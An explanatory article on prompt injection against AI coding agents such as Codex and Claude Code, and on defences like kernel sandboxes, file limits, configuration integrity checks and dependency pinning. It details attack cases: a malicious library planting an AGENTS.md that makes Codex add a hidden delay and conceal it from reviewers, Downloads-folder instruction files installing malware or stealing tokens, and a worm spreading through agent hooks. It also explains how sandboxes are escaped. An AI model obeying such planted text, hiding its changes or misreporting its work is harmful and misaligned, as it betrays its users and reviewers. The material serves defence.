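# Mitigating prompt injection in AI coding agents: file access limits, integrity monitoring and dependency pinning

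## How a coding agent comes to follow planted instructions

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. Examples include Claude Code, Codex, and the agents in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers run these agents on their own machines or inside automated build services, usually with the same access to files, credentials and the network as the person who started them. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes a passage that the model reads and mistakes for an instruction, and the agent does something its user never asked for. The damage in a chatbot is often no worse than a bad answer, but a coding agent can leak an access token, add a backdoor to the source code, or run an attacker's program under the developer's account.

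Four practical defences limit that damage: restricting which files the agent can read and write, keeping its configuration files identical to an approved version, pinning the versions of packages and plugins, and raising an alert when a file changes unexpectedly. All four act on the software around the model and do not make the model better at recognising planted instructions. The steps in a single turn of an agent's work show why the defences are placed there.

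### One turn of the loop

An agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a harness, which is the program that carries out the model's requests and can refuse them. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) describe how these parts work in a cycle. The model reads its context, which is the full transcript of the session so far. It then proposes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and concrete arguments, such as a file to open or a command to run. The harness executes the call and appends the result to the context. The model reads the longer transcript and proposes its next step.

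Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The model proposes running the test suite, and the harness runs it and adds a few hundred lines of output to the context. The model then proposes opening the file named in the error, editing it, and running the tests again, and it stops when they pass. The developer typed one sentence, and nearly everything else in the context came from the repository or from programs that ran along the way.

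Bouras and colleagues treat the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted, and anything from the working repository or command output as untrusted. The harness can track that difference, but the model receives one continuous sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), an article on a survey by the security organisation OWASP, identifies the root cause as the lack of a reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

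### Where planted text enters

Security researchers distinguish two forms of prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, as *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines it, the adversary adds instructions to the user's input or the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the adversary puts them in outside content, such as a web page or document, that the model later reads. The distinction is less clear for coding agents. Lee and colleagues class a poisoned rule file as direct injection, while Bouras and colleagues class the same kind of file as indirect. For a defender, the origin of the text matters more than its route. By that criterion the rule file is indirect injection, because a third party wrote the text and the agent reads it while working and treats it as an instruction.

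Planted instructions can reach the agent through five entry points inside an ordinary project folder, or workspace. The agent reads documentation, such as a README, to understand the project, and it reads comments in source files along with the code. The harness automatically loads instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, as guidance for the project. The fourth entry point is skills, which are reusable prompt templates for particular jobs. The fifth is command output, which anyone who controls a test, a script or a package can write. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* adds sources from outside the folder: issue reports, pull requests (proposed code changes), review comments, changelogs and fetched web pages.

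Command output is easy to overlook as a source of planted instructions because people think of it as a measurement rather than a message. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a repository that researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme built to exploit this. The repository contained no malicious code. One of its packages failed on first use with an error message that included a suggested fix, and while recovering from the error, the agent ran a program from the attacker's server. The agent had considered the literal command but not what it would execute.

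Issue reports have a different weakness, since a person and an agent may not see the same text. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found an issue in Google's Gemini CLI project that looked to its maintainers like an ordinary bug report. A hidden comment in it was meant to make the project's issue-sorting agent expose an access token.

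A workspace can contain agent configuration, which consists of the instruction files, settings, hooks, skills and tool-server declarations that shape what an agent does. Only the model interprets instruction files. A sentence in AGENTS.md has no effect until the model reads it and decides to act on it, so a more sceptical model may decline. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically when a given event occurs, such as the end of an edit. An MCP server is a helper program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, and a declaration in a configuration file can be enough for the harness to start it. The model doesn't decide whether the hook runs or the server starts in these cases, so training the model can't prevent either.

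Configuration files that can start programs are attractive to an attacker who controls only text. Bouras and colleagues cite a vulnerability in the Cursor editor (CVE-2025-54135) in which planted text led the agent to create an MCP configuration, which resulted in remote code execution. The attack worked because the agent could write a file that could start a program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that hooks, skills and local MCP configurations often run outside the sandbox, the environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts what a process and its child processes can reach. MCP servers also add their tool descriptions to the model's context.

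### Packages, manifests and lockfiles

Much of a project's code is written by strangers and comes in packages, which are bundles of code that developers download from a public registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The project's manifest lists the packages it needs, often with a range of acceptable versions. Those packages need others in turn, and a package that the project uses only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency. A lockfile records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency, usually with a hash, a short value computed from a file's content that changes if the content changes. Installing a package can execute code, so OWASP recommends reviewing install scripts as security-critical. OWASP also notes that agents routinely change lockfiles while doing other tasks, and that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change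 miss these edits. A compromised package can do harm quickly. In March 2026, a compromised release of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models, was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it stayed on PyPI, according to Help Net Security.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a deputy is a program that acts with privileges on someone's behalf. It becomes a confused deputy when another party can influence what it uses those privileges on. Bouras and colleagues describe coding agents this way. The harness holds the user's privileges, the model names the files and commands they apply to, and untrusted text influences which ones it names. In the agent's environment, naming a resource is often enough to act on it, a condition they call ambient authority.

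The opening example shows that a successful attack can look like an ordinary edit. A developer asks the agent to fix some failing login tests. An attacker has altered a test file so that running the tests prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, along with a replacement value. If the agent puts that value in the key file, the attacker can forge login tokens. The key file is an ordinary source file in the workspace, and the task calls for editing source files. The operating system allows the edit because the developer's own process is writing to the developer's own file.

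On GitHub the gap between the two parties is even wider, because any account can file an issue, and the maintainers' agents that read it often hold tokens that can change the repository. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo confirmed in issues and pull requests, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project runs. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow definitions, so the attackers had evidently read those definitions first.

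One response is to change what the agent is allowed to do instead of changing the model's judgement. Capability checks, for example, compare every tool call with permissions that the harness stores out of the model's reach. Most effort so far has gone into the model's judgement.

### Why training and classifiers give no guarantee

Model providers train their systems to distrust instructions in untrusted text, and some products put a classifier, a separate model that flags suspicious passages, in front of the agent. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they rely on wording to identify illegitimate instructions, and the attacker controls the wording. For example, a README may include an instruction to run a setup script before the tests. The agent should usually follow it, but an attacker could write the same instruction.

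*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a model without a reliable boundary between instructions and data cannot guarantee that it will refuse planted instructions. It does not claim that defences relying on refusal always fail, and it considers them useful as one layer among several. It also quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 under indirect injection by an adaptive attacker, one who observes failures and revises the text. The attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), so the model evidently resists some scenarios much more firmly than others. Even so, this resistance offers little protection against an attacker who can retry freely.

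Fixed test sets hide this weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static attacks, which use set templates, with adaptive ones against the same defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the highest success rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Defences that rely only on prompting do worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an adaptive search beat two of them more than 95% of the time.

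*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that evolved its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application code, which checked each response before delivery, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, and its decisions did not depend on how persuasive the attacker's text was. However, the trial covered secrets leaking from a model's answers, not coding agents, and filtering out a known secret is easier than recognising a harmful edit.

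### From the 2025 editors to current models

The most frequently quoted attack success rate, 84%, comes from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested mid-2025 versions of the Cursor and GitHub Copilot editors. The team wrote 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and placed them in coding rule files, which serve as instruction files. They then asked each editor to do a routine refactoring and logged the commands it ran. The attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases in Cursor's automatic mode, depending on the project. On one of those projects, Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of any combination of editor and model, at 41.1%.

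Several choices in the set-up favoured the attacker. Both editors ran commands without asking for approval, and the team ran each test once. An attack counted as a success if the editor ran a matching command, even if the command failed to achieve its purpose, although a manual check found that 89.6% of the successes did carry out the full action. In a smaller experiment with 20 payloads, the developer's own phrasing made little difference, but some versions of the payload without their persuasive framing succeeded once or not at all. Even in 2025, these models were more likely to follow instructions in a file if they seemed to be part of the task.

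Current models do far better against crude attempts. Nakibly and Babo, of the security vendor Radware, examined about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 attacks, or roughly one per 3.3 million. They then replayed the attacks against five models, including members of the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families. Four never complied, and the fifth, a small, fast model, complied in 19% of cases. These results are encouraging, but the replay was offline, with mock tools and a single response to each attack, and nobody rewrote failed attempts. The search also covered only hidden text, so the count excludes injections in plain view.

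Attacks that researchers design for the purpose succeed more often. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports success rates for standard indirect injection of 23.3% against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code's lower rate may partly reflect doing less, since it completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 70.0% for Codex. Bouras and colleagues tested five small Python repairs with a single model, qwen3.5-flash. When no policy restrained the agent, it carried out the injected action in 47 of 75 runs. It still completed 72 of the 75 repairs, so a developer who checked only whether the tests passed would not have noticed the attack.

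An agent's vulnerability depends on its task as well as its model. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in 20 real repositories and ran 1,920 trials of Codex with GPT-5.4, counting an attack as successful when a planted secret reached their mock server. The success rate was 8.6% when the user asked for a bug fix, 14.8% for a new feature, 24.9% for setting up the project and 45.5% for running the tests. An agent setting up a project tends to inspect the build files, whereas one running tests tends to use the test files without inspecting them. Because the payload was code in repository files and not just persuasive text, these rates cover more than prompt injection. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant combination they compared, and Codex with GPT-5.5 remained among the most vulnerable.

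Zhu and colleagues also gave the agent written security rules, including a ban on executing unverified code. The agent gave more warnings, but successful attacks did not clearly become rarer, often because the warning came after the code had run. A rule in the context is more text for the model to weigh, and it cannot stop a command that the harness has already executed.

### Four points at which to intervene

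Defences outside the model can act at different stages of an attack. The measures below follow the steps of an attack demonstrated by NVIDIA's red team, in which a malicious dependency rewrote a project's AGENTS.md file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* recommends several of these measures, along with the company's own security tools.

Pinning a package or plugin means specifying one exact version or commit instead of a range, which prevents a malicious new release from entering the project just because it is the newest.

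File access limits apply when a program tries to read or write a file. The harness can refuse the agent's request for a given path, or a sandbox can block the operation for the agent and every process it starts.

Integrity controls act when the harness loads a file. They block or reveal any change from the approved version, no matter which program made it or how plausible the new text sounds.

An integrity monitor detects when an instruction file, hook or lockfile has changed and alerts someone who can investigate. By then, the agent may already have read the new version.

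## A dependency that rewrites the agent's instructions

On 20 April 2026, NVIDIA published a demonstration by its AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team used a software package to make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, act against its user's wishes. In the scenario, a developer wanted a different greeting in a small program. Codex added a five-minute delay instead, and the summary of its proposed change did not mention the delay.

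### From the library call to the pull request

The team built the scenario around a program in the Go language that prints "Hello, World!". The program passes its greeting through a library called echo, which returns whatever text it receives. The team also wrote echo and deliberately made it malicious. Codex worked in a container, an isolated environment for a single task, with the agent's internet access off. A setup script fetched the library before the work began.

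The developer asks Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". When the program calls the library, the library checks for an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) that is set in Codex's containers. On an ordinary developer's machine the variable is missing and the library only returns the text, so anyone who tests the package there sees nothing wrong. Inside Codex, the library writes an AGENTS.md file into the current folder before returning the text.

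The planted file contains rules for any AI agent that works on the project. They tell the agent to add a five-minute pause at the start of every Go program's main function, to leave the pause out of its summaries and commit messages, and to put these rules above the user's request. NVIDIA reports that Codex detected the file and followed it. Switching off internet access did not stop the attack, because the instructions arrived inside the library and the resulting code went out in the pull request.

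NVIDIA says the write happens during the build step, but the code in its post puts it inside the library's main function, Echo. Go does not call a package's functions when it downloads or compiles the package, so the file appears only when something runs the program, such as an agent checking its edit or a test that calls the function. A scanner that looks for install scripts would find none. A check of the project's instruction files before the session would pass, because the malicious AGENTS.md does not exist yet. The write also comes from the developer's own program, so a rule that covers only the agent's editing tool does not apply to it.

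According to OpenAI's documentation, cited by security engineer David (2026) in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, Codex reads its instruction files before it does any work. If Codex already did this in 2025, either the file appeared halfway through the task and the agent came across it while working, or an earlier step ran the program before Codex loaded its instructions. NVIDIA does not specify which happened, so a defender has to allow for both.

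### The misled summariser

The planted file led Codex to write a second prompt injection into the source code. In a comment above the delay, Codex asked AI summarisers to leave the delay out and describe the change according to the user's original request. The model that writes pull-request summaries read the comment along with the code, and its summary omitted the delay.

This concealment works only on people who rely on the summary. The diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, still shows the delay and the comment in plain English. The attack was also clumsier than necessary. The planted rules included an instruction for Codex to ignore the user's request, and anyone who ran the modified program in the post would wait five minutes and then see the old greeting, "Hello, World!". An attacker could leave out that instruction and let the agent also do the requested work, as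 it did in most of Bouras and colleagues' trials. One extra line is much easier to miss in a pull request that changes several hundred lines.

NVIDIA describes a single scenario and gives no success rate. It reported the attack in July 2025, so the scenario is weak evidence of how current models would respond to the same file.

### OpenAI's reply

NVIDIA sent OpenAI a technical report and a working example on 1 July 2025. On 24 July, OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary malicious dependency and whether a reviewer could see the change in the diff. NVIDIA replied on 28 July, citing attacks that adapt with the help of AI and the limits of manual diff review. After the report passed through its internal channels, OpenAI concluded on 19 August that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and said it planned no changes.

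OpenAI's reasoning, as far as the published conclusion reveals it, has four steps:

1. The attack requires a malicious dependency in the project.
2. A malicious dependency can already run its own code in the agent's environment.
3. That code can already achieve what the redirected agent achieves. If the job calls for a language model, the code can use an inference API, a service that returns a model's output over the network.
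4. The injected instructions therefore add no significant risk.

The attack needs a malicious dependency, which already runs code. The argument depends on whether that code could do as much damage without the agent. It probably has enough access, since the permission that let the library write AGENTS.md would also have let it rewrite the main program directly. With the agent, however, the attacker also gets a change that outlives the container, is adapted to the project, and comes with a misleading report to the reviewer.

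Code running in a container loses its access when the container shuts down, but a change that the developers merge stays in the repository even if someone later discovers and removes the malicious library. This matters most for packages that developers use only for testing, because these never reach the finished product but source code that the agent has altered does. An attacker gains less from this with a library like echo, which is part of the finished program and could cause the same delay there without any change to the source.

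Adaptation matters because an attacker who publishes a malicious package doesn't know which projects will install it. With ready-made attack code, the attacker has to guess at file names and structure, whereas an agent given a written instruction can work them out. The demonstration barely tests this advantage, since a short script could also find a Go main function and insert a line. An attacker would want a model for a harder task, such as weakening a permission check in unfamiliar code. OpenAI's point about inference APIs is a good answer when the malicious code has network access. In this demonstration it probably had none, because the library's function runs only when the program runs and the agent's internet access was off, which would leave Codex's own model as the only one available.

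A malicious library can change a file by itself, but the misleading report would be the hardest part of the attack to produce alone, because the agent writes the account of the work that reviewers read. If the library had edited the source directly, an agent still following its user might have noticed the unexplained line and mentioned it. But the redirected agent made the change itself and presented it as the work the user had requested.

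OpenAI is right that the attacker gains no new permissions. Even if Codex stopped loading unfamiliar AGENTS.md files, a hostile package would still be running in the container. NVIDIA calls OpenAI's conclusion "a fair assessment" but says agents add a new dimension to the existing risk from dependencies. NVIDIA's point seems correct, because risk also depends on how long an attack lasts and whether anyone notices it, and a redirected agent helps the attacker prolong the attack and hide it.

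NVIDIA recommends having security agents audit AI-generated pull requests, pinning exact dependency versions, and scanning packages. It also recommends limiting agents' file access, enforcing the integrity of configuration files, and setting alerts for unexpected changes or suspicious code, as well as using its own garak scanner and NeMo Guardrails filter. Pinning alone would not have helped in this scenario because the library was malicious from the start.

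OpenAI's reply covers only attackers who can already run code. An attacker who can only place a text file on a computer has much more to gain from an agent that follows the file's instructions.

### An AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes such a file on a customer's computer. A coding agent had followed instructions in an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder and tried to install function-color, a known malicious npm package. The firm, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reports that its software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

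Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security built a web page that saves an AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click, but this is only one possible explanation. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tested the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox by default save such a file without asking, although they show a download notification, while Brave asked for approval.

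Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes what happened when researchers ran the attacker's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine to see what it would have done without the block. The file is a 13 KB document that resembles routine engineering guidelines, with the attack near the end. Its length and dull tone evidently help, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Whatever task the user sets, Codex first adds an entry to its own settings and then installs the package. The entry isn't limited to the Downloads folder, so the attacker's command runs again each time Codex starts, even in unrelated projects.

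Codex carried out the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless program that opens a calculator in place of the malware, and the researchers ran the real package only once, so the figure is limited evidence of the harm that would have followed. David notes that the package belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows systems, whereas the planted file started the installation through a macOS feature. It is unclear what the package would have done on a Mac.

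The researchers then tried Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. They wrote their own CLAUDE.md file to steal the user's login token. It contained an instruction to save a settings change, described as setting up a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests, each carrying the token, to the researchers' server. According to Help Net Security, the agent complied about 50% of the time, and a captured token was enough to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers also ran code within the same session. The 90% and 50% figures can't be used to rank the two products, because the attacks differed in text and goal.

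KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) states that the firm's post is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures. It also reports that since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when a folder contains no CLAUDE.md. An attacker can now reach both agents with one file name, though the same text may not work on both.

The attack also requires someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers do this, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* mentions more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code there. The habit exists, but the first figure includes customers who do it only occasionally, and the second is hard to interpret without the total number of sessions. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the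 user has worked there.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. OpenAI's reply to the Red Team was similar, but it was persuasive because the attacker in that case could already run code on the computer. If the file here did come from a web page, the attacker would have gained that ability only through the agent. The design could also change so that the harness declines to load instruction files from Downloads or stops the agent from editing its own settings. Blocking the settings change would have prevented both the lasting foothold in Codex and the redirected traffic in Claude Code.

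Until then, the firm advises users not to start agents in Downloads, to read any instruction file they didn't write before an agent does, and to keep approval prompts and sandboxes on. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace their login token, since whoever stole it could use it as a live session.

### The Miasma worm

In the Downloads case, the model had to read a document and decide to act on it. The Miasma worm relied mostly on configuration that runs without any decision by a model. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* documents a wave on 3 June 2026 that spread in parallel through malicious npm packages and changes to GitHub repositories. SafeDep sells tools that detect malicious packages.

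In the repository of mantine-datatable, a JavaScript project, the attacker's change claimed to update dependencies but updated none. It added a 4.3 MB program and set up five ways to start it:

| Tool | What starts the program | Does a model have to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook, when a session opens | No |
| Gemini CLI | A hook, when a session opens | No |
| VS Code | A task, when someone opens the folder | No |
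| npm | The project's test command | No |
| Cursor | A rule telling the agent to run the program as project setup | Yes |

Only the Cursor rule is a prompt injection, so a model that recognised every malicious instruction would have blocked that route but not the other four. The VS Code task doesn't require a coding agent, so part of the danger comes from older editor features.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes two more launchers from the same campaign, for the package managers Composer and Bundler. According to SafeDep, most tools that run commands when a developer opens a folder or starts a session first show a one-time trust prompt, which developers click through without reading. In *Your agents answer to Hades*, written for the security vendor Pillar Security, Fogel (2026) reports that several of the worm's hooks run with no prompt. The two accounts may differ because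 a developer who has already trusted a folder doesn't see the prompt again.

Once it runs, the program collects credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub and uploads them to public repositories that the attacker controls. It then uses stolen GitHub tokens to plant the same files in every repository they can reach. SafeDep found that one of the repositories for stolen data appeared about 25 seconds before the first change to mantine-datatable. Within 49 seconds, the worm had altered five of the same maintainer's repositories. SafeDep has not confirmed how the attacker first gained access but considers a stolen token the likely explanation.

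A GitHub search found 123 repositories with the worm's hooks, although SafeDep gives 121 in its other post. Both are probably undercounts, because the search covers only the indexed default branch of each repository. One affected project was Microsoft's durabletask, where the attacker used a contributor's stolen token and backdated the change to 2020. Fogel reports that a later form of the worm, Hades, reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June.

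OpenAI's argument partly applies here too, since an attacker who can write to a repository could hide malware in its source code. But that malware would do nothing until someone built or ran the project, while the planted configuration can start the program as soon as a developer opens the folder, even just to read the code. Removing the malicious npm packages doesn't prevent this, because the planted files remain in the developer's copy of the repository.

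Such files are also hard to recognise as malware. The attacker recompiled the main program between waves, and SafeDep found three different hashes across four accounts, so a blocklist of known hashes would soon be out of date. The small files that launch the program look like ordinary settings. Google Cloud describes a similar configuration file, in a folder named "coding-challenge", that VirusTotal's security engines missed for several days. A Mandiant analyst has since confirmed that it is malicious.

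Comparing a project's configuration with an approved version does not require recognising malware. It would have revealed Miasma's additions to mantine-datatable as soon as they arrived. It offers less protection when a developer downloads an unfamiliar project that has contained a malicious file from the start, because there is no approved version to compare against.

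## Where a file limit is enforced, and what enforcement costs

A file limit is a rule that maps a process, an operation and a path to one of three outcomes: allow, deny or ask. It doesn't depend on the file's content, so it needs no approved version to compare against. For example, a developer might allow the agent's programs to write anywhere in the project folder, deny them any write to the terminal's settings, and have the agent ask before it changes a neighbouring project. An unfamiliar repository can still mislead the agent, but the agent can then damage only what the rules let it access.

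The harness and the kernel can each enforce file limits. The harness receives every tool call before carrying it out. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every system call, the request a program makes to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. The harness has more information about the task but much less about what happens on the computer.

### One forbidden write, attempted twice

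Suppose a rule denies writes to .zshrc, a file in the developer's home folder. The shell runs the commands in this file whenever the developer opens a terminal, so a line added there would run with the developer's full access, outside any agent session.

On the first attempt, planted text causes the model to add the line with the agent's editing tool. The tool call includes the file's path, so the harness can check the path against the rule and block the edit.

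On the second attempt, the write is in a helper function that the project's tests use. The model proposes running the tests, and its tool call contains the test command but not the name of the file, so the harness allows it. The helper function adds the line while the tests run. The library in NVIDIA's demonstration created its AGENTS.md in the same way, as a side effect of running the program. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance explains that a harness can't see or control what a program does once it has started, and that attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one. A harness could check the tests before running them, but it would have to predict the behaviour of every library they load.

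If the kernel enforces the rule, the second attempt fails too. The sandbox restricts the shell that starts the tests, and every process the shell starts inherits the restriction, so the kernel returns an error when the helper function tries to open .zshrc for writing. This works even if nobody foresaw how the write would happen, but only if the process making the request is inside the sandbox. Some products run the editing tool in the harness's own process, outside the sandbox, so only the harness's check applies to the first attempt.

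Enforcement in the kernel also has weaknesses. The kernel normally answers a system call at once, with success or an error, rather than waiting for a developer to decide. Products therefore implement "ask" in the harness, which prompts the developer after a command fails to choose whether to run it again without the restriction. Kernel rules also don't account for the purpose of a write, so a rule that lets an agent edit source files would have allowed the forged signing key in Bouras and colleagues' example.

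In some agents, only the harness checks file access. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on its user's computer, and three similar programs. In all four, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes outside text, so an attacker who takes over the text-processing code can interfere with the file controls. They left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled. They say a useful sandbox has to cover every route by which an agent can affect the system, since one uncovered helper program is enough to defeat it. This requirement applies to coding agents too.

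### What the operating system offers

On Linux, a process can use a kernel feature called Landlock to restrict its own access to files. It lists the folders it may read and the folders it may write, and the kernel then enforces the list on that process and its children. This requires no administrator rights, and the process cannot undo it. A second feature, seccomp, filters system calls by type. It can stop a program from mounting a disk, for instance, but it is poorly suited to file rules because it can read only the raw numbers passed to the kernel, not the path they point to. Many agents use a tool called bubblewrap, which starts a program with its own view of the file system, where folders outside the permitted set are read-only or missing.

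Apple's macOS has a built-in framework, Seatbelt, that applies a profile of permitted operations to a process and everything it starts.

A container gives a whole environment its own view of files, processes and network. Programs confined by containers, Seatbelt, bubblewrap or Landlock all share a kernel with the rest of the computer. NVIDIA considers this a real risk for coding agents, since they run arbitrary code by design and that code can attack a flaw in the kernel directly. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel still has to escape the virtual machine. gVisor is an intermediate option that handles a program's system calls in a separate kernel, which runs as an ordinary program.

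Stronger isolation makes escape harder, but it does not change what the agent may do inside. If a developer gives a virtual machine write access to the project folder, a test running in that machine can rewrite AGENTS.md as easily as one running on the developer's own machine. Codex was already working in a container when NVIDIA's library redirected it.

### Sandlock and the five-millisecond sandbox

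Agents start many short programs, sometimes dozens a minute, so a sandbox that starts slowly would noticeably delay them. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for this workload that needs no administrator rights, container image or virtual machine. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes the program as open source.

Sandlock enforces a rule differently depending on whether it can be set before the program starts. Rules about which folders the program may read or write can be, so Sandlock passes them to Landlock, and the kernel applies them by itself. Seccomp blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock does not cover. Other decisions depend on what the program does while running, such as which server it contacts. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a small trusted process outside the sandbox, which allows it, refuses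 it or carries it out on the program's behalf.

Sandlock creates a child process and restricts it with Landlock and seccomp. The child then waits until the supervisor is ready before loading the untrusted program, so no untrusted code runs without the restrictions.

When a supervisor inspects a paused system call, the program could replace a harmless value with another after the check but before the kernel reads it. Sandlock avoids this race for network connections by copying the address once and using that copy for both the check and the connection. It avoids the race for file paths by leaving path rules to Landlock. If Sandlock can't decide safely, it denies the call.

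The supervisor also lets the surrounding application tighten the rules during a run. For example, installing packages requires network access and permission to write to the dependency folder, but the tests that follow may need neither. The application can cut off network access when it detects that the test runner has started. Wang and Zheng warn against using the same detection to ban programs by name, because hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it.

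Sandlock can also save a program's file changes in a separate folder. The program runs as if it had changed the original files, and the developer can inspect the changes before accepting or discarding them. This would suit a package installation whose effects the developer can't predict.

On a workstation with a six-core AMD processor, Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start of a trivial command, for a total of about 6 ms. Docker, the most widely used container program, took roughly 44 times as long. At that rate, sixty short commands would take about a third of a second with Sandlock and 16 seconds with a new Docker container for each command. A developer who keeps one container open for the whole session waits for it to start only once, so the gap matters mainly when every command needs its own restrictions. Wang and Zheng also list approximate start-up times of 30 ms for bubblewrap, 100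 ms for Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine, and 200 ms for gVisor, but they benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker themselves.

Once running, the Redis database handled as many requests under Sandlock as without it, within measurement noise. That test used the fixed rules, which the kernel applies without the supervisor. The default mode for holding writes back sends file operations through the supervisor, and the paper reports no timing for a large build in that mode.

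There is less evidence that Sandlock confines programs. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders and connecting to a server not on the allowed list, and all ten gave the result the rules required. The checks show that the rules work as written, but none involved an attacker trying to escape. Sandlock does not start on Linux versions older than 6.12, and its threat model excludes kernel flaws. Wang and Zheng recommend a virtual machine for running code from strangers on shared servers.

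### Why hooks and MCP servers escape

A process inherits the restrictions of the process that started it, so when the harness runs a shell command in a sandbox, the sandbox also restricts whatever that command starts. The harness itself is unrestricted, and it starts hooks and local MCP servers directly. They therefore have the developer's full access even when every shell command runs in a sandbox.

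This gap is common because, as NVIDIA reports, many products sandbox the agent only when it uses a command-line tool. A sandboxed program can escape by writing a hook into a configuration file in the project folder, where it is allowed to write. At the next matching event, the harness runs the hook outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces every rule correctly, but the rules allow writes to a file from which the harness takes commands. NVIDIA therefore wants products to block every write by the agent to its own configuration, wherever the file is, without letting the user approve an exception.

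A second remedy is to put the harness inside the sandbox along with everything it starts. A planted hook would then run under the same limits as a shell command. The harness needs network access to its model and write access to its own working files, so this sandbox has to be less restrictive than one around a single test run.

### What Claude Code and Codex cover

Claude Code and Codex use the same operating-system tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, but they draw the boundary in different places.

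Anthropic's documentation, as of October 2026, describes a sandbox that is off by default and covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's own file tools run outside it and follow permission rules that the harness checks, so the Read tool may still be able to open a path that the sandbox closes to shell commands. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside it, with the user's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists ways to enclose the whole agent, including containers, virtual machines and the sandbox runtime, a separate program still in beta. The table applies this documentation to the attempted write to .zshrc.

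| What attempts the write | Do permission rules see it? | Does the shell sandbox stop it? | Does a boundary around the whole agent stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's editing tool | Yes | No | Yes |
| A test started by a shell command | No, only the command | Yes | Yes |
| A hook | No | No | Yes |
| A local MCP server | No, only the tool call | No | Yes |

A developer who relies on the shell sandbox therefore needs permission rules as well. The University of Vermont makes this distinction in its guide for Claude Code users and adds that users can't override an administrator's deny rule in the permission system, but they can give sandboxed commands more read access.

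Several defaults in Claude Code favour convenience. Sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, but they can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, whereas Sandlock would refuse to start. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model can propose running it again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt before the retry unless an earlier rule already allows that command. NVIDIA warns against stored approvals because an attacker can later exploit a legitimate one. Administrators and users can change these settings so that Claude Code refuses to start without a sandbox and ignores requests to retry commands outside it.

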